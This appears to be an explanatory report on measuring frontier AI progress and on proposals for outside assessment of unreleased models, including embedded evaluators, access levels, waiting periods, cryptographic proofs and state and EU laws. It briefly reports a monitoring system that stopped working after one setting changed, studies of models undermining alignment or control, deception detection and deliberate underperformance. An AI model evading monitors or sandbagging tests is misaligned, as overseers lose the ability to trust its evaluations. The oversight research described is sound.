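Every figure in points a year assumes that a point means the same amount of ability at each level. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has this property. Time horizons are the clearest example. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours was more than double that of Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to hours, this increase would be larger than all previous progress in AI, but on the usual logarithmic chart it is an ordinary step.

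Epoch's index avoids such an extreme result, but its intervals also depend on the curve that Epoch assumes. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because replacing each model's score with its rank barely changes the overall picture.

A bigger problem is that designers build new benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day. If AI progress slowed and designers responded with tests that were only slightly harder but much more sensitive to small differences, scores could keep climbing at the old rate. Epoch's method can detect this, but only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis also suggests that the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon, may reflect a flaw common to both measures.

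The objection weakens claims about the speed of progress, but it mostly doesn't affect the order of the models or the dates. If a company's staff had a model at a certain level in February and the public got one at the same level in June, the delay was four months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Measuring a lead this way is therefore more reliable than measuring it in points and converting them to months at an assumed pace.

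Two companies' rates of progress can also be compared by how long each took to make the same gain on an index. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, 259 days later. Anthropic effectively reached 150 with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and passed 161.7 with Fable 5 in June 2026, 197 days later. Anthropic took about three-quarters as long as OpenAI, and its lag fell from 109 days to 47.

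Stretching or compressing the scale between those levels would not change these times, but errors in the scores could, since each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction. The release dates also include whatever delay each company chose. Using the dates when staff got access would remove that delay, but so far METR has published them only for some of Anthropic's models.

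## Proposals for opening unreleased models to outside assessment

METR could date some of Anthropic's internal models because Anthropic chose to give it access, but other companies can refuse. Several proposals would make such access more regular through contracts, limits on how companies use their own models, or law. Most of their proponents care more about safety than measuring capability, so a proposal can serve its main purpose well and still reveal little about how fast models are improving.

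### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final snapshot shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, which can arise while the company is using the model internally. Evidence about capability also arrives late, since staff may have worked with the model for months by then.

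Embedded evaluators could also look for results that a company left out. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can search the company's test records is more likely to notice a missing benchmark than METR was with the list of scores it received for Mythos 5.1.

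*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research group GovAI, sets out a detailed plan for such assessments and draws on two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify the agents' activity and largely stop monitoring it. In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The work was planned for two days but took six, and using AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. The investigators could not query the model involved, so they could not measure its abilities directly.

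The paper works through seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, on what terms, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators:

- get the same access as employees who do similar work, and hear the reasons for any refusal;
- work at the company continuously;
- publish detailed reports at least every quarter;
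- keep editorial control, while the company may redact narrowly defined sensitive information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable;
- tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

The paper warns that with one-off reviews, a company could invite evaluators mainly when it expects good findings. Those reviews would then be a selected sample, like the proofs that companies choose to announce. Continuous access would prevent this selection. US regulators already station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and keep examiners at the largest banks.

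Quarterly reports would be frequent enough to follow the capability trend. The record on Epoch's index rises 14 points a year, or 3.5 points a quarter. That is roughly the uncertainty in one model's score, so monthly reports would mostly record noise.

The paper's minimum scope covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them, and whether models behave as intended, but it doesn't include measuring capability. Evaluators with this access could still see internal test results and training snapshots, and the paper suggests they review records of how quickly models are improving at AI research. The most useful additions for judging the trend in capability would be the date when staff got each model, its scores, and the number of attempts behind each announced result.

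The main drawbacks are risks to company secrets and demands on skilled people's time. Evaluators who work in an office see and overhear more than remote testers do. Companies can issue managed laptops, restrict what leaves the building, and make evaluators wait before joining a rival. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Job moves are a real concern in AI evaluation too, since a member of METR's team for its November assessment had discussed a job with Anthropic.

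Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Teams of six at each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* would require 24 people, and their organisations might have to move them off pre-release testing. Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may become too sympathetic to it, so the paper suggests that colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

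On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

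A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

| Term | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
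|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Same as comparable staff | Employee-like | Within an agreed scope |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly | METR publishes, with no company veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined | Narrow | Confidential information |

Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to the recommendations, but Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish.

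Even narrow redaction rights could let a company hide much of the evidence about capability. Amodei's proposed limits would let a company remove commercially sensitive information, and the reasons for a company's fast progress almost always are. Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment was that the details could speed up other developers, which would probably also qualify. An agreement could instead list a few figures that the company may not redact, such as the date staff got each model and the model's scores on an agreed index.

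OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them, and Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Neither project is designed to measure capability, but Transluce's findings could help readers interpret capability scores. A low score is weaker evidence of low capability if OpenAI's tests would not detect a model underperforming on purpose.

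Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but found that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the limits might keep Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell an inconclusive result from a reassuring one.

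According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded team's results are hard to repeat because other testers can't use the same systems. A company could help by keeping each model snapshot available for a second evaluator.

### Levels of access for testers

Readers of a test report also need to know how much of the model the testers could examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three standard levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

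| Level | What testers can do | Information from the company | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send prompts and read answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, grey box | Also see some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3, white box | See all internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the test |

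At AL1, a success proves that the snapshot can do the task with the tools it had, but a failure may still be due to safeguards or poor elicitation. Testers can rule out some of these explanations if the company switches off the safeguards and lets them read the model's reasoning.

The token probabilities available at AL2 can make some scores more precise. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly. If testers sample one answer per question, random sampling gives the score a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If they can read the probabilities, they can calculate the 60% directly. This method works less well for models that reason at length before answering, or for long tasks in which success depends on thousands of tokens.

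AL3 gives the best chance of finding an upper bound, which METR could not establish for Mythos 5. Testers can train the model briefly on a type of task to bring out an ability that it has but doesn't normally show. If the model still fails, it is more likely that it lacks the ability. Success after long training is harder to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new.

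Evaluators also need enough time, since they could learn less from three days of white-box access than from a month of black-box access. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' time with models before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and that Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access also exposes more of the company's secrets. For example, testers can use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. The paper's main remedy is an interface that lets testers run certain analyses without getting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Building and supervising the interface would still take staff time, and some companies have few people with the right experience.

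### Release before internal use

Companies could also make internal models easier to judge by releasing them. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined principles for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

A waiting period would give invited evaluators more time, but it would not by itself give outsiders a model to test. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Even the short, fourteen-day version of the waiting period includes ten business days, so it would allow one test of that length before the model could help build its successor, if access began on the first day.

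In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Outsiders could then test every model that contributed to the next generation. The absence of public reports of a dangerous ability would also be useful evidence, as it was after three months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6.

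Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. A release takes work on safeguards, interfaces, legal questions and general-purpose training that a company doesn't need for its own research. A delay of the same length also creates a larger gap when progress is faster.

The rule could slow companies considerably. If the 90 days had started when Fable 5 launched on 9 June, Anthropic could not have used a Mythos-class model to build its successor until 7 September, 195 days after staff first had one. But the rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to release a model sooner, so the actual delay might have been shorter. The rule would also have to specify whether the 19 days when Fable 5 was offline counted towards the 90.

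Some capabilities would stay hidden even if companies complied fully. For example, a company could keep a model private and use it only for mathematics. Patel would also allow public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that rivals could not use them to catch up. Public testers then could not measure the skill that matters most for accelerating AI R&D. Trusted evaluators would need a version without that restriction.

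The main objection is that some models are too dangerous to release. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already think so. Patel replies that a model whose safeguards are too weak for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its successor. In Patel's view, the problems a company has to solve before releasing a model safely are a subset of those it has to solve before using the model internally in this way.

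This is persuasive when the worry is that the model may act against instructions, but less so when the worry is misuse. Some of a public model's millions of users will try hard to get help with a weapon, whereas a company can limit internal access to people it has vetted. A model could therefore be safe enough for its developer's researchers but too risky for the public. In that case, a restricted release to a wide range of testers would provide some of the missing evidence, though much less than public use would.

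Brinton proposed a simpler rule, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. The public would then have access to a model by the time its developer began using it for research, but the rule would not guarantee outsiders 90 days to test it first. Brinton argued that companies would keep most of their revenue and that the US could keep its lead over China.

Other critics think the proposed waits are too short to slow AI development much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect was limited because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*,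 welcomed the idea but recommended a longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

These forecasts estimate how much a wait would slow progress, not how much evidence it would provide. Even if Patel's rule barely delayed superintelligence, outsiders would learn more about the models involved. Rules that delay only public releases would leave outsiders knowing less, because companies could keep improving and using their internal models. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between internal and public models could be very harmful.

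### Proof of which model answered

A released model may differ from the one a company tested, as happened with o3 and Llama 4. Cryptography could help outsiders check for this without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves among the tools for examining models privately.

To use a zero-knowledge proof, the company first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced the answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without being able to recover the weights from it. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs agreed software and signs a record of what it ran. It usually needs less computing than a zero-knowledge proof, but users have to trust the chip's maker.

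Fingerprints alone would have exposed Meta's substitution on LMArena. Anyone could have calculated the downloadable Maverick's fingerprint and found that it did not match the tested version's. For a closed model such as o3, customers would have needed proofs to know which weights had produced their answers. But even a small update changes the fingerprint, so a mismatch does not show whether the models differ much in ability.

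Such a proof can't show whether the company has a stronger model, trained this one on the test, or gave it hints in the prompt. Because models use random numbers to choose their words, a company could also run a question many times and publish a proof only for the best answer, without revealing the other attempts. Testers could prevent this by supplying the random numbers themselves and requiring a proof for every question.

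The largest practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce proofs. According to Charnock and colleagues, these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and be easier to use before testers can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

### Legal duties

Existing rules require some outside review, but they focus more on risk than on capability. Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summary may include evidence about capability, but this requirement does not make any scores public.

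The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues matched their access level AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a company could sometimes meet the standard with black-box access, which is poorly suited to establishing an upper bound on a model's capabilities.

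Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements, according to the text that Charnock and colleagues quote in their paper on embedded assessments. A company could pass that audit and still publish a misleading benchmark score. Yearly audits would also be too infrequent to track changes in capabilities.

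Amodei's proposed legislation would apply to internal models earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. Lifland supports all three requirements. If the law also made companies publish the date staff first got access to each model, analysts could compare companies' internal progress without relying on voluntary disclosure.
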